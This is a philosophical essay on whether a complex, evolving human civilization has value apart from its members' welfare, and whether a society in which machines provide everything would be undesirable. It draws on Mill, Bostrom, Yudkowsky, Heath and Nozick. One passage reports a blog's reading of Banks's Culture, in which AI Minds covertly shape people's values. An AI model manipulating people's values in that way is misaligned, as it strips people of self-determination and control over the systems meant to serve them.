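# The value of a complex, robust and evolving human civilization apart from what it produces

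## The claim and the terms it uses

Many moral philosophers judge a society by how well its members' lives go. Some writers add that a civilization can be valuable for its own sake, whatever it does for its members. A further idea is that its complexity, robustness and continued evolution are part of what gives it this value. Together, these ideas give a reason to object to a future in which machines provide everything, because such a society could be rich and still have lost this value.

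Two hypothetical societies of ten million people have the same food, housing, medicine, entertainment and life expectancy. In the first, the residents grow the food, train the doctors, argue over the laws and repair the bridges. Each generation learns how to do these things from the last and does some of them differently. In the second, machines supply everything. Someone who counted only goods and services would rank the two as equal. Does the second lack anything, and would the lack matter if its residents never felt it?

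The second is a machine-provided society, meaning one whose whole material output comes from machines. (There are four versions of it, from one with no conscious beings at all to one where people are active and in charge.)

### Material output and civilization

Material output means the goods and services a society produces and the comfort, health and safety they provide. It includes both a hospital's treatments and its patients' recovery. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes expected machines to take over most human work. Skidelsky (2024) explains in *The Machine Age* that Keynes thought efficient production was good only as a means. Once people had met their material needs, they would have room for a good life, though Keynes did not claim that they would necessarily choose one. On this view, we can infer from equal output that two societies have the same means, but very little about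 how they use them.

A civilization is a lasting society together with its institutions, knowledge, arts, skills and practices, which each generation passes on and changes. The treatments in the hospital are output, while the medical knowledge behind them, the schools that teach it and the custom of sitting with the dying are parts of the civilization. In the first society, there would be no treatments without the knowledge. The second society might still have the treatments when no human being has the knowledge any longer.

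A civilization also outlasts its members. English law has outlived everyone who was alive in 1850. *'Humanity'*, an essay on what that word refers to, similarly observes that most people, when pressed, do not think humanity is simply all living humans, and seem to treat it as a kind of corporate entity, independent of its parts. "Civilization" is even less like a name for all living humans, because it covers what people share and hand on as well as the people themselves.

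### Final and instrumental value

Something has instrumental value if it is good because of what it brings about, and final value if it is good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions about why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that they get what they need, and that is perhaps good because it pleases them. If we keep asking why, we eventually have to answer that something "just is" good. That thing has final value, and the goodness of everything before it in the chain derives from it. If the chain ends at pleasure, the pleasure has final value and the help has instrumental value.

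Older writing uses "intrinsic value" for what is here called final value, and the encyclopedia keeps the older term. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, separates two contrasts that the older term conflates. One is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means. The other is between intrinsic value, which in her strict sense comes from what the thing is like in itself, and extrinsic value, which comes from its relations to other things. A favourite example, from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may be valuable for its own sake, but only because of its history, so an identical pen from the same workshop would not be. Examples like this support the general claim, stated by Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) in *A Distinction in Value Intrinsic and For Its Own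 Sake*, that some final values are not intrinsic.

A civilization's final value, if it has any, might likewise rest partly on its past, including who built it and from whom they inherited it. A perfect copy without that past would then be worth less. The pen example also affects how to look for final value. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who wrote *Principia Ethica* (1903), proposed imagining a thing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would still be good. Lincoln's pen, alone in an empty universe with no Lincoln in its past, would fail this test. If Kagan is right that the pen has final value, a thing can fail Moore's test and still have final value.

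A thing can have both kinds of value. Korsgaard mentions luxurious instruments, which people value for their own sake, but only if they are useful. A legal system might likewise be worth having both for its own sake and for the peace it keeps.

### Good for someone, and good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines a person's well-being, or welfare, as what is "good for" them, meaning how well their life goes from their own point of view. Being good for someone differs from simply being good. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Health is good for a villain, though one may well doubt that it is a good thing for the villain to be healthy.

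Welfarism is the view that only the well-being of individuals has final value. According to Heathwood (2010), it is easy to confuse what is good for a person with what is good, because it is usually a good thing when someone gets what is good for her; for a welfarist, it is the only thing that makes a situation good. If a universe contained one Vermeer and never had any viewers, someone who thinks beauty has final value could say that it was better than an empty universe, but a welfarist could not, because nobody in it would benefit.

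The same distinction answers a question about the version of the machine-provided society that has no conscious beings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such an "uninhabited society" in *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Unpicking Extinction*, a forum post, objects that he does not explain what would be bad about it, or for whom. It would not be bad for anyone, since no one would be there, but a welfarist can still call it worse than an inhabited society whose members live well, because it contains none of the well-being that, on their view, makes situations good. A critic who is not a welfarist may think it lacks other valuable things too.

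Premise 1 of the argument below is that a civilization can be good, which differs from the claim that things can be good *for* a civilization. Philosophers discuss whether a group can have well-being of its own, and one might say that a plentiful harvest is good for a civilization much as rain is good for a plant. That would not show that the civilization's existence is good, since things can also be good for a criminal gang.

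Both notions have critics. Moore thought that "good for me" added nothing to "good", because calling my pleasure good for me could mean only that the pleasure is good or that my having it is good. Peter Geach objected to plain "good", arguing that whatever is good is good relative to some kind of thing, as a good singer is good as a singer. Judith Thomson argued that whatever is good is good in some way and never "just plain good". Michael Zimmerman replies that Moore's notion of plain "good" already names a way of being good, a moral one, so Thomson's thesis doesn't count against it. If Geach or Thomson were right and Zimmerman's reply failed, premise 1 would need rewording before anyone could assess it. A complaint on behalf of the residents of the machine-provided society would be unaffected, since it needs only "good for".

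### The argument in five premises

The argument is a reconstruction. It combines claims from different authors, and a writer who holds one premise need not hold the rest.

1. A civilization can have final value beyond its members' welfare.
2. Complexity, robustness and continued evolution are part of what gives it that value.
3. The civilization in question is the human one, and a machine civilization would not make good its loss.
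4. When machines provide everything, human civilization loses these features.
5. The loss outweighs the gain in prosperity.

Conclusion: a machine-provided society is undesirable even if it is prosperous.

The closest published claim to premise 1 is in Frick (2020), *On the survival of humanity*. Frick compares two reasons to keep humanity going. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives, and the other is that sustaining humanity is the fitting response to its final value. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, rejects the second kind of reason and names the two positions. On the "welfare aggregation view", the value of humanity's future is only the sum of the goodness of future lives, while "additional value views" add something to that sum. The word "beyond" makes premise 1 an additional value view, so someone who accepts it can still care about welfare as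 much as before. Frick writes about humanity, however, and the reconstruction replaces it with "civilization".

Premise 2 names the features that matter. Complexity is the organization of many different parts that depend on and respond to one another, and scientists measure it in several competing ways. Robustness is a society's ability to keep going through disturbances or recover from them. Continued evolution is ongoing change in a society's practices, knowledge and values through variation, selection and deliberate revision. The phrase "part of" leaves room for other sources of value, such as a civilization's art or age.

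Premise 3 is that a successor civilization, meaning a civilization of machines that takes the place of the human one, would not fully make up for the loss of human civilization. The argument needs this premise because the machines in the second society might have institutions of their own, as intricate and adaptable as the ones people had let go. In that case, someone who cared about complexity wherever it occurred would have lost nothing.

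Premise 4 is mainly a claim about cause and effect that a historian or an economist could investigate, whereas the other premises are mostly value judgments. The word "loses" implies that human civilization has the features now. It also covers all three features, though a society could lose one without losing the others. For example, machines might make a society more robust but stop it evolving. The argument would then have to rest on the features that were lost, and any gain in the others would have to be weighed against that loss.

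### Worse in one respect, and undesirable overall

If premises 1 to 4 are true, the machine-provided society lacks something of final value that the human-run society has, and nothing in it makes up for that particular lack. It is therefore worse in one respect. Whether it is worse overall depends on what else it offers, and only premise 5 is about that.

A little notation makes the gap visible. Let W be the value of the members' welfare in a society, and C the final value of its civilization beyond their welfare. Assume for simplicity that the two add up, and that prosperity counts only through what it does for W. Then premises 1 to 4 give

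C(human-run) > C(machine-provided),

while premise 5 says that

C(human-run) − C(machine-provided) > W(machine-provided) − W(human-run).

Only the second inequality implies that the human-run society has the larger total, W + C. In an invented example, the human-run society scores 100 for welfare and 20 for civilization, a total of 120, and the machine-provided society scores 5 for civilization. The machine-provided society is worse overall if it scores 110 for welfare, a total of 115, and better overall if it scores 130, a total of 135. In both cases it is worse in one respect, civilization, by 15 points.

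"Undesirable" here means worse, all things considered, than the human-run alternative. A society can be undesirable in this sense without being bad outright, and at 115 the machine-provided society would still be far better than nothing.

Fanciullo compares two futures. In one, humanity continues indefinitely, but every life is miserable and there is no chance of improvement. In the other, humanity dies out. Fanciullo would choose extinction, and expects that people who think humanity has additional value could agree. If they do, they hold that the miserable future is better in one respect, because humanity survives, but worse overall.

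The two societies described at the start produce the same output, so the second gains no prosperity to offset its loss. If their members are also equally well off, any loss under premises 1 to 4, however small, makes the second society worse overall. Premise 5 is hard to establish only when the machines make people better off than they could have made themselves.

### Rejecting the machine-provided society on welfare grounds

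A welfarist may also prefer the first society, because equal output does not guarantee equal welfare. Theories of well-being fall into three standard groups. Hedonists hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists name several goods that benefit a person whether or not that person enjoys or wants them. On any of these theories, life in the second society may be worse. Its residents may be bored and lonely, which hedonists count as bad for them. They may want to be useful to each other and find that nobody needs them. If the objective list includes accomplishment or living by one's own values, they may lack something good for them even if they are content.

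On this view, only well-being has final value, and life in the machine-provided society deprives people of some of it. That loss is greater than what they gain in comfort, so the society is undesirable. This argument does not depend on premises 1, 2 or 3. It still weighs a loss against a gain, but both are measured in the residents' well-being. Refuting premise 1 would therefore not show that the machine-provided society is desirable, and disliking that society is not by itself evidence that someone accepts premise 1.

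We can find out which objection a critic has in mind by supposing that people in the two societies are equally well off, according to whichever theory of well-being the critic thinks correct. Then either the societies don't differ in boredom, loneliness and missed accomplishment, or the second society makes up for these in some other way. A critic concerned only with welfare should now be indifferent between the two. A critic who still prefers the first society is relying on premise 1, or on some other value outside welfare, such as justice in how people divide what they have.

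## A prosperous society in which machines provide everything

A society in which machines produce everything comes in four versions, which differ in whether anyone is alive to use the goods, what people do all day and who makes the decisions.

| Version | Who lives there | What they do | Who directs society | What has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No conscious beings | Nothing | Machines | Everyone who could benefit, and everything people did |
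| 2 | People | Consume what machines supply | Machines | Human skill, work and teaching, and human control |
| 3 | People | Study, play, make art, raise children | Machines | Human control over where society goes |
| 4 | People | Study, play, make art, raise children | People | The need for human labour |

The people of version 4 elect governments and decide what the machines build. They can still train as surgeons, although no patient needs a human surgeon. Version 3 also has busy theatres and universities and might look the same to a visitor, but if the residents voted to close a power station, the machines would keep it open. Version 2 resembles E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which people sit in separate rooms and a machine brings them everything. Version 1 has factories and warehouses but no people.

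Premise 4 is that human civilization loses its complexity, robustness and continued evolution when machines provide everything. This is trivially true of version 1, which has no humans. It is plausible for version 2, where nobody practises anything. It is far from obvious for version 4, because people could choose to keep up their courts, orchestras and laboratories. Recoiling from version 1, with its working factories and no people, is therefore not yet a reason to oppose automated farms in a democracy.

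### Mill's automatons

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined that automatons in human form could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases, and even put up churches and say prayers. He argued that replacing the men and women of the more civilized countries of his day with these automatons would still be "a considerable loss", even though he thought those people were "starved specimens" of what human beings could become.

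In Mill's example, automatons replace people, unlike in a society where automatons grow the corn and people eat it. If they replace everyone and feel nothing, this is version 1. A welfarist can agree with Mill entirely, because the exchange removes everybody whose life could go well.

Just before this passage, Mill discusses someone who lets the world choose his plan of life. Mill admits that such a man might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asks what his "comparative worth as a human being" would be. His example of the automatons is an extreme version of the same point. The houses and prayers are the same, so if something has been lost, it must lie in the people who used to build and pray. Mill thinks people develop by making choices, since mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He compares human nature to a tree that has to grow on all sides,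 rather than a machine built after a model.

We can extend this argument to versions 2 and 3, although Mill did not. Idle people would get no practice in judging or choosing, and people steered well by machines would be like Mill's guided man. Here too, the loss would be in the people themselves. Mill titled the chapter "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being", and he says that the best we can say of any condition of human affairs is that it brings people nearer to the best they can be. By that standard, institutions have instrumental value, because they are good for what they do to people.

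Some of Mill's phrases come closer to premise 1, the claim that a civilization can have final value beyond its members' welfare. He says individuality makes human beings "a noble and beautiful object of contemplation" and makes the human race "infinitely better worth belonging to". But he admires individuals in the first phrase, and in the second he admires the race because of the individuals in it. He also warns that civilization might die out without original people, as in the Byzantine Empire, but he says this to persuade readers who do not want liberty for themselves that other people's originality is useful to them. So the automaton passage, even in context, does not show that a civilization has value of its own.

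### Bostrom's two scenarios

Mill's automatons replace people all at once, but *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how a society could lose its conscious members gradually while growing richer. Bostrom begins with uploads, people whose minds run on computers after detailed brain scans. Engineers learn to separate these minds into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic because it can rent an arithmetic module. Then it rents a language module, and eventually an executive module to make its personal decisions. Bostrom calls such uploads "mindless outsourcers". They are more efficient, so they drive out the uploads that keep all these abilities for themselves. In the end, the whole economy might consist of modules and colonies of modules, with nobody conscious left.

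Bostrom imagines a society with parts that are smarter and more intricate than anything that exists today, but he thinks its wealth would be "of no avail because there would be nobody there to benefit from it". He explicitly denies that the problem is that machines have replaced biological humans. His objection would disappear if the machines were conscious and had welfare that mattered.

Bostrom's comments on organizations count against premise 1. He notes that states and corporations are complex and have people as their parts, yet we usually value them only so far as they serve human needs, and we "kill" them without compunction when they stop doing so. In a footnote he adds that some nationalists think a nation state has moral standing of its own, but that most of us reject this. The scenario also poses a problem for premise 2, since it has a great deal of complexity and, if Bostrom is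 right, no value at all. A defender of premise 2 could reply that complexity adds value only when conscious beings take part in it, which the scenario cannot test because it has no conscious beings.

In Bostrom's other scenario, "all-work-and-no-fun", conscious beings survive but do only repetitive work aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". They no longer joke, dance, fall in love, play games, do philosophy or bring up children. Bostrom calls this world radically impoverished. He uses both scenarios to question whether evolution will reliably lead anywhere good.

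The drudgery scenario doesn't fit any of the four versions. If the workers are uploads, machines do supply all the output, but the workers are also the society's people, and they are very active. The scenario does show that activity alone isn't enough, so "active" in versions 3 and 4 must mean doing things worth doing. The workers themselves bear the loss, so a welfarist can object to it as easily as anyone else.

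### Yudkowsky's objection to the Culture

The best-known example of version 3 is the Culture, a fictional civilization in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. It is about eleven thousand years old, and vast artificial intelligences called Minds run its ships and population centres. It has no money, because its machines can meet practically every demand. People redesign their bodies, release drugs from glands in their own brains and typically live for about four hundred years in perfect health before choosing to die. Banks told Jude Roberts in 2010 that he had begun imagining the Culture by the 1970s, partly because the British science fiction he was reading seemed "a bit miserablist" and the American too right-wing.

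Banks gave the Culture one desire it cannot satisfy by itself, "the urge not to feel useless". The Culture has a branch called Contact, which studies less advanced civilizations and often interferes in their history for what it believes is their own good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, makes several smaller complaints about the Culture in *Amputation of Destiny*. Its games are very complicated, but nothing lasting depends on them. People who want something ask a Mind for it instead of working out how to get it themselves. After four centuries they seem no smarter, whereas he would like them to grow gradually into Minds.

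Yudkowsky's main complaint would remain if all of that were fixed. He compares the Culture with C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children fight the White Witch alongside Aslan, a lion who could have beaten her without them. The children, he says, are "just along for the ride". Without Aslan, they would have had to win the war themselves. The people of the Culture are in the same position as the children, because a Mind could do anything they do better. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a life with the Culture's technology, lifespan, health, wealth, freedom and opportunity, but without Minds. Anyone who would prefer that life has to admit that the Minds have a drawback, even if they are worth having overall. He thinks the drawback is that "the humans need to be needed", and the Minds don't need them.

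He thinks Contact does not solve this. The Minds could do Contact's good works faster and better, so they give people roles in it only to make them feel useful. Rescuing victims also cannot give life a lasting meaning, since one day there may be no victims left. Life in the Culture therefore needs to change unless it is good enough to justify itself.

Yudkowsky does not want to prevent minds greater than ours from ever existing. People might grow into them, and new people might be created as Minds from the start. He is concerned for people already alive, who might prefer to remain the "main characters" for now. He treats their preference as informative but not conclusive.

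His talk of "destiny" suggests that he objects on behalf of human civilization, but one of his remedies suggests that he objects on behalf of the people in it. He would accept human-level people with a different emotional make-up, who did not feel overshadowed by greater Minds. If that would be enough, the fault in the Culture was that its people had a need it could not meet. This remedy would not satisfy someone who valued human self-direction for its own sake, because the Minds would still be in charge.

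One reader of the essay argued that the Culture's people do need the Minds, to protect them from humans who would wreck a good society to gain power. That is a reason to keep the Minds, but it does not make people any more necessary to them. The same reader suggested that trade would keep humans useful, since a country that is worse at producing everything can still gain by specializing. Someone replied that if a Mind can make a thousand times as much from the same materials, it is more efficient to give the materials to the Mind. Another reader pointed out that if people can grow into Minds, the fastest will get there first and overshadow everyone else. Yudkowsky's problem would then return even if nobody built an artificial Mind.

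### Two darker accounts of the same society

*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025) is a blog post by someone who enjoys reading novels against their obvious meaning and treats Banks's narrators as people who have absorbed the Culture's ideology. The Culture's population is vastly larger than Earth's and comes from several species, yet its members share nearly all their values. Apparently there are no sociopaths, and the Culture has to recruit an outsider when it needs one. No one uses the limitless wealth to raise an army of clones. The blogger concludes that the Minds control what people are like, possibly through subtle propaganda but more probably through genetic changes, and that people are "closer to pets than independent agents". The Culture also destroys Minds that go rogue, from which the blogger infers that the founding Minds' values are locked in.

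Much of this relies on what the novels leave out. A novel may have no clone armies only because the plot doesn't need them, but the blogger rules out such explanations at the start. A commenter on the post also mentions *Look to Windward*, a Culture novel in which two groups argue for centuries over an enormous cable-car project, which suggests that its people do disagree. If the blogger's reading is right, though, people in the Culture would lack control over their own values as well as their society, and the society would have stopped changing. The blogger objects on grounds of justice and self-determination, and a welfarist with an objective list could include self-determination on it. The end of change is different because, under premise 2, continued evolution is one of the features that give a civilization final value.

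The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), finds Banks's Culture empty even without any hidden manipulation. He calls a culture functional when it helps a society feed, defend and reproduce itself, and he observes that this need limits what the culture can be like. For example, a society under constant military threat admires warriors, and an industrial society admires punctuality. Markets and bureaucracies now do much of this work almost mechanically, so cultures compete less on how well they organize people and more on how readily they spread. Heath thinks Banks imagined the end of this process, when technology has solved all the practical problems and the most contagious culture wins.

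When machines provide everything, all work becomes a hobby. Heath says hobbies are fun but cannot give a life meaning, because nothing would change if you stopped. It is also unclear how people would choose between so many possible lives when they can alter their sex, appearance, skills and brain chemistry at will. People in the Culture find their purpose in Contact, which turns other societies into copies of the Culture. Heath concludes that the Culture "exists only to reproduce itself".

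Heath is writing about version 3, but his reasoning also applies to version 4. When machines grow the food, harvest customs no longer help bring it in, whoever governs the machines. Practical needs may have been holding a society's practices together, which gives premise 4 a possible mechanism. But Heath's account is doubtful support for premise 2. The Culture he describes survives an enormous war and spreads wherever it goes, yet he finds nothing in it beyond its own reproduction.

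Heath's claim about hobbies is too strong. His own test is whether anything would be different if you stopped. Friendship is optional, but it passes this test even in a society where neither friend ever grows food, because dropping a friend would change something for that friend. One reader also objected to Heath's conclusion, arguing that every society spreads its own way of life, including the religious empire that fights the Culture in *Consider Phlebas*, so reproducing itself does not make the Culture special.

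### Purposes after all the problems are solved

Twenty years after writing about the mindless outsourcers, Bostrom considered a future in which AI goes very well. According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, his *Deep Utopia* (2024) separates two stages. In a "post-scarcity" utopia, AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost. In a "post-instrumental" one, it is also better than people at tasks such as bringing up children. Parents can still believe that no one else could do their job as well when machines take over farming and medicine, but they lose that belief in the second stage.

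Bostrom nevertheless thinks most people would have things to enjoy for their own sake, such as good food. They might also set themselves difficulties, perhaps by settling a new planet and trying to rebuild civilization from nothing. The Economist argues that competition for status would probably survive too, because however rich everyone becomes, only some people can have tickets to the most popular events. It also argues that people keep doing things that machines do better, citing the growth of interest in chess since the computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

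Chess is a good example for activities people already enjoyed, but a weaker one for those they do mainly for the result, such as accountancy. The example also comes from a world in which chess players still have jobs and bills to pay. Bostrom's settlers are a better test of premise 4. They would farm, make laws and repair bridges, and their children would learn from them and do some things differently. If that could last, a complex, evolving human civilization could still exist when machines could provide everything. The weak point of this example is the rescue service. Heath would ask whether anything would change if the settlers stopped farming, and very little would if machines stood ready to deliver food.

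Nobody knows whether people could be happy indefinitely if they kept choosing new purposes. The Economist introduces the problem with Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which an immortal character called Peer re-engineers himself to have one passion after another, from higher mathematics to opera to table legs.

### How much influence individuals have already

In 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge offered a different reply to the fear of gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence as AI systems take over the economy and government. Millidge argued that most individuals already have almost no power. If they left their job, someone much like them would do it. Their purchases don't move prices, their vote almost never decides anything, and they have no say in which technologies engineers invent. Even their influence on their children's beliefs is moderate. Yet most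 of them are reasonably happy and find meaning in their families and hobbies. He saw little reason for people whose letters a bureaucracy already ignores to care whether the bureaucrat is a machine. Millidge assumed that they would still receive some share of what the machines produced, as everyone in the machine-provided society does.

This counts against Yudkowsky's view if being a "main character" means influencing history, since very few people ever have. It counts less against the idea that people need to be needed. A nurse on a night shift has no effect on history, but her patients need her. Machines would take that away only if they also took over caring for people, as they do in Bostrom's post-instrumental utopia.

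Millidge's argument is also about individuals. He grants that disempowerment would be very bad from the viewpoint of a unified humanity. Both could be true, because people could lose a power that they held only in common, and each of them might hardly notice. English speakers, for example, made their language together and go on changing it, though a single speaker doesn't change English by dropping a word from her vocabulary. A defender of premise 1 can say that losing such a shared power would be a loss even if nobody's life went worse.

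He does raise a harder problem for anyone who values human self-direction. Even now, nobody steers society as a whole. Fashions, housing costs and moral values change without anyone deciding they should, and governments often cannot stop these changes. If so, no society has ever fully matched version 4's description of people in charge, and moving from the present to version 3 would take away less than the table suggests. It would still take away the human origin of the changes. Today, even an unplanned change in English spelling comes from people writing to one another.

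### The experience machine

Critics of a life of comfort often appeal to a 1974 thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, without your knowing, while connected, that the machine was producing it. His examples in a 1989 retelling included writing a great poem, and loving someone and being loved in return. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have experiences. Philosophers widely took this to refute hedonism, and any other theory on which only experiences can make a life go better.

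Nozick's story matches none of the four versions, because only one person plugs in and society carries on without them. If everyone plugged in and machines kept them alive, the result would be version 2. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his instruction to ignore "who will service the machines if everyone plugs in". That question has an answer in a society where machines provide everything, because other machines would do the servicing.

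Later researchers asked whether people refuse because they value reality or because of status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for leaving things as they are. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice by telling students that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. One group read that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and a third read nothing about the life outside.

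In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers gave one group of first-year students Nozick's original offer and gave other groups altered versions. In the version he considers least biased, students decided what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. For his conference talk *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers surveyed American adults online. He gave one group a tidied-up version of Nozick's offer, and gave another group the same offer but added that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines.

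| Study | Who answered | Situation | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | 79 students | Nozick's original offer | 84% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Students | Stranger, half his time already in a machine | 45% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Already in a machine; real life is in prison | 13% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Already in a machine; real life not described | 54% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Already in a machine; real life is rich, in Monaco | 50% |
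| Weijers, 2018 | 140 adults | Tidied-up offer | 58% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 adults | Same offer; family and friends all in machines | 32% |

De Brigard argues that status quo bias explains these reactions, and that Nozick's intuition is therefore not evidence that people value being in touch with reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds risk aversion as another possible cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 13 per cent figure as the result of reversing the choice, but does not mention that these students would have been leaving the machine for a prison. About half chose reality in the other two groups. That is still well below 84 per cent, but that figure comes from a different experiment, and in a group of 24 each student counts for about four percentage points.

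Weijers later broke down the difference of roughly 40 points between his two scenarios. Removing irrelevant factors from Nozick's story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and neutralizing the status quo for another 12. On these figures, status quo bias explains less than a third of the gap, unless some of it also contributed to the effects of the other changes. Weijers had found a similar effect in an earlier run with slightly different wording, in which about 60 per cent of 124 students recommended the machine for a stranger who had already spent half his time in one, against 48 per cent of 93 for a stranger who had not. He concludes that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter.

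Even in that scenario, 45 per cent wanted the stranger to live in reality, although his experiences in the machine would be far more enjoyable. Some may not have accepted the terms of the story. About a third of those who refused Nozick's original offer gave reasons that ignored its terms, for example that the machine might break down. But that probably doesn't explain every such answer. Many people probably value reality but would give it up for enough pleasure.

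People also value one another. Basil Smith, another critic of De Brigard, had objected that students who left the machine would lose everyone they knew there. The 2018 survey fits his objection. The share choosing reality fell from 58 to 32 per cent when family and friends had already gone, even though respondents would never have real contact with them again in either case. Much of the apparent attachment to reality seems to have been attachment to particular people.

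### From one person's choice to a whole society

Nozick asks what is good for the person in the machine. If an unbiased survey found that nearly everyone chose reality, we would naturally conclude that contact with reality benefits a person. That would strengthen the welfarist's case against version 2, but it would not support premise 1. Some of the people who refused to enter the machine mentioned their responsibilities to others, which are irrelevant to Nozick's question. Those responsibilities matter when we judge a whole society, but in version 2 machines would look after the children and the sick, so people would not have this reason to stay out.

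Status quo bias could distort judgments about societies just as it distorts judgments about lives, because everyone who considers the machine-provided society lives in one that people run. *Reversal test*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a way to check for this bias by treating the proposed change as the existing state of affairs. Suppose you were born on a planet where machines had provided everything for three centuries, and a reformer proposed that people take back the farms, operating theatres and courts, even though this would cause some hunger and more deaths in surgery. Someone who would vote against both this reform there and full automation here needs a reason other than familiarity.

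One possible reason against the reform is that it would disrupt the lives and friendships that people on that planet already had, much as De Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew by leaving the machine. To set such losses aside, we can compare two distant planets that will never change and that we will never visit. We can compare the two societies of ten million people, with equal output, in the same way. If we still prefer the one where people repair the bridges, status quo bias is a less likely explanation, though our own upbringing may still affect our answer.

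Kelly Inglis came closer than any of these experimenters to asking about a whole society. In a 2021 study, she described a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure, without even a simulated world, and only 5.3 per cent of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve. The result concerns an extreme form of version 2, in which people do not even have the illusion of doing anything. It cannot be used against versions 3 and 4, in which people write plays, quarrel about cable cars and bring up children.

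## A civilization as something valuable apart from its members' welfare

Several philosophers have defended claims like premise 1, that a civilization can have final value beyond its members' welfare. But most of them wrote about humanity or about particular valuable things, and extending their claims to a civilization takes a further step.

### Moore's two worlds

Moore used his isolation test against Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who thought beauty worth producing only if someone might contemplate it. Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has seen or ever will see. One has mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other is a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world exist, and if he was right, welfarism is false.

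Later in *Principia Ethica*, however, Moore said that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with someone's enjoyment of it. He considered personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty the best things he knew of, and both need conscious people.

A civilization is harder to imagine in isolation than a landscape. English law alone in the universe, with no judges, lawyers or defendants, would be only shelves of paper. To test whether a civilization has value of its own, we have to keep the people and hold their welfare fixed, as in the earlier comparison of two equally well-off societies.

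Moore's principle of organic unities explains how two societies with equal welfare could still differ in value. According to this principle, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Moore distinguished a thing's value "as a whole", which comes from the way its parts combine, from its value "on the whole", which is the total:

value on the whole = sum of the values of the parts + value as a whole.

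Suppose forty musicians in one town meet every week to play symphonies, while forty in another each play at home with a machine supplying the other thirty-nine parts. If every musician gets 2 units of well-being from an evening's playing, individual well-being totals 80 in each town. Someone who thinks it good in itself that people make music together might add 10 for the orchestra as a whole, giving the first town 90 and the second 80. This added value can also be negative. If forty people in a third town got the same enjoyment from watching a flogging, their evening might be worth much less than 80 even before we counted the victim's pain.

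The principle allows the extra 10 but doesn't justify adding it. A welfarist can accept that some wholes differ in value from the sum of their parts, perhaps within a single life, and still hold that the orchestra adds no value beyond what the players get from it.

### Frick's argument for sustaining humanity

Frick begins with the argument from additional lives, a case for keeping humanity going that he rejects. On this argument, an extra happy life makes the world better, all else equal. The longer humanity survives, the more happy lives there will be. So it is better, all else equal, if humanity survives longer, and we have a moral reason to make sure it does.

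Frick objects that this argument ignores how lives are spread over time. If we only want as many happy lives as possible, it is just as good for many trillions of people to live at once and then die out as for the same number to live over a million years. Most people want humanity to go on for a long time, but feel no need to fill the Earth with as many people as it can feed.

He also disputes the first step. Many people accept what the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, that adding a person whose well-being falls within some range makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome thinks we have to give up this intuition, and a small example shows why.

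| Outcome | Ann's well-being | Ben's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Ben never exists |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adding Ben at level 4 is plainly better than adding him at level 1, so the two additions cannot both leave the world exactly as good as before. Defenders of the intuition therefore take "neither better nor worse" to mean that the worlds with and without Ben are not precisely comparable, much as two very different artists may not be.

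On this reading, outcome 2 is neither better nor worse than outcome 1. Outcome 3 is better than outcome 2, because the same two people have more well-being in total and share it equally. If outcome 3 were worse than outcome 1, outcome 2 would be too, which contradicts the intuition. So outcome 3 is not worse than outcome 1, even though Ann has lost two units and the only other change, Ben's arrival, is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it keeps Ann's loss from making the outcome worse.

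Frick accepts the greediness. He argues that the intuition, properly stated, does not imply that all other gains and losses count the same after people are added. In his view, well-being has only conditional value. How well people fare matters if they exist, but that is no reason to create them. On this view, extra happy lives in many cases make the world neither better nor worse, and the argument from additional lives fails.

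Frick's own reason rests on humanity's final value, which he traces to its capacities for complex language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art, music and science, and its sense of history. People who recognize the value of a great painting or an animal species care whether it survives, and Frick thinks humanity calls for the same response. This doesn't require wanting there to be more people, just as someone who cherishes tigers wants the species to last but may be content without the largest possible number of them. Frick, crediting Korsgaard, makes an exception for things that are fleeting by nature, such as a concert, which we can savour without wanting it to go on for ever.

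He does not say how strong our reason to sustain humanity is, and he thinks it would probably give way if future lives were not worth living.

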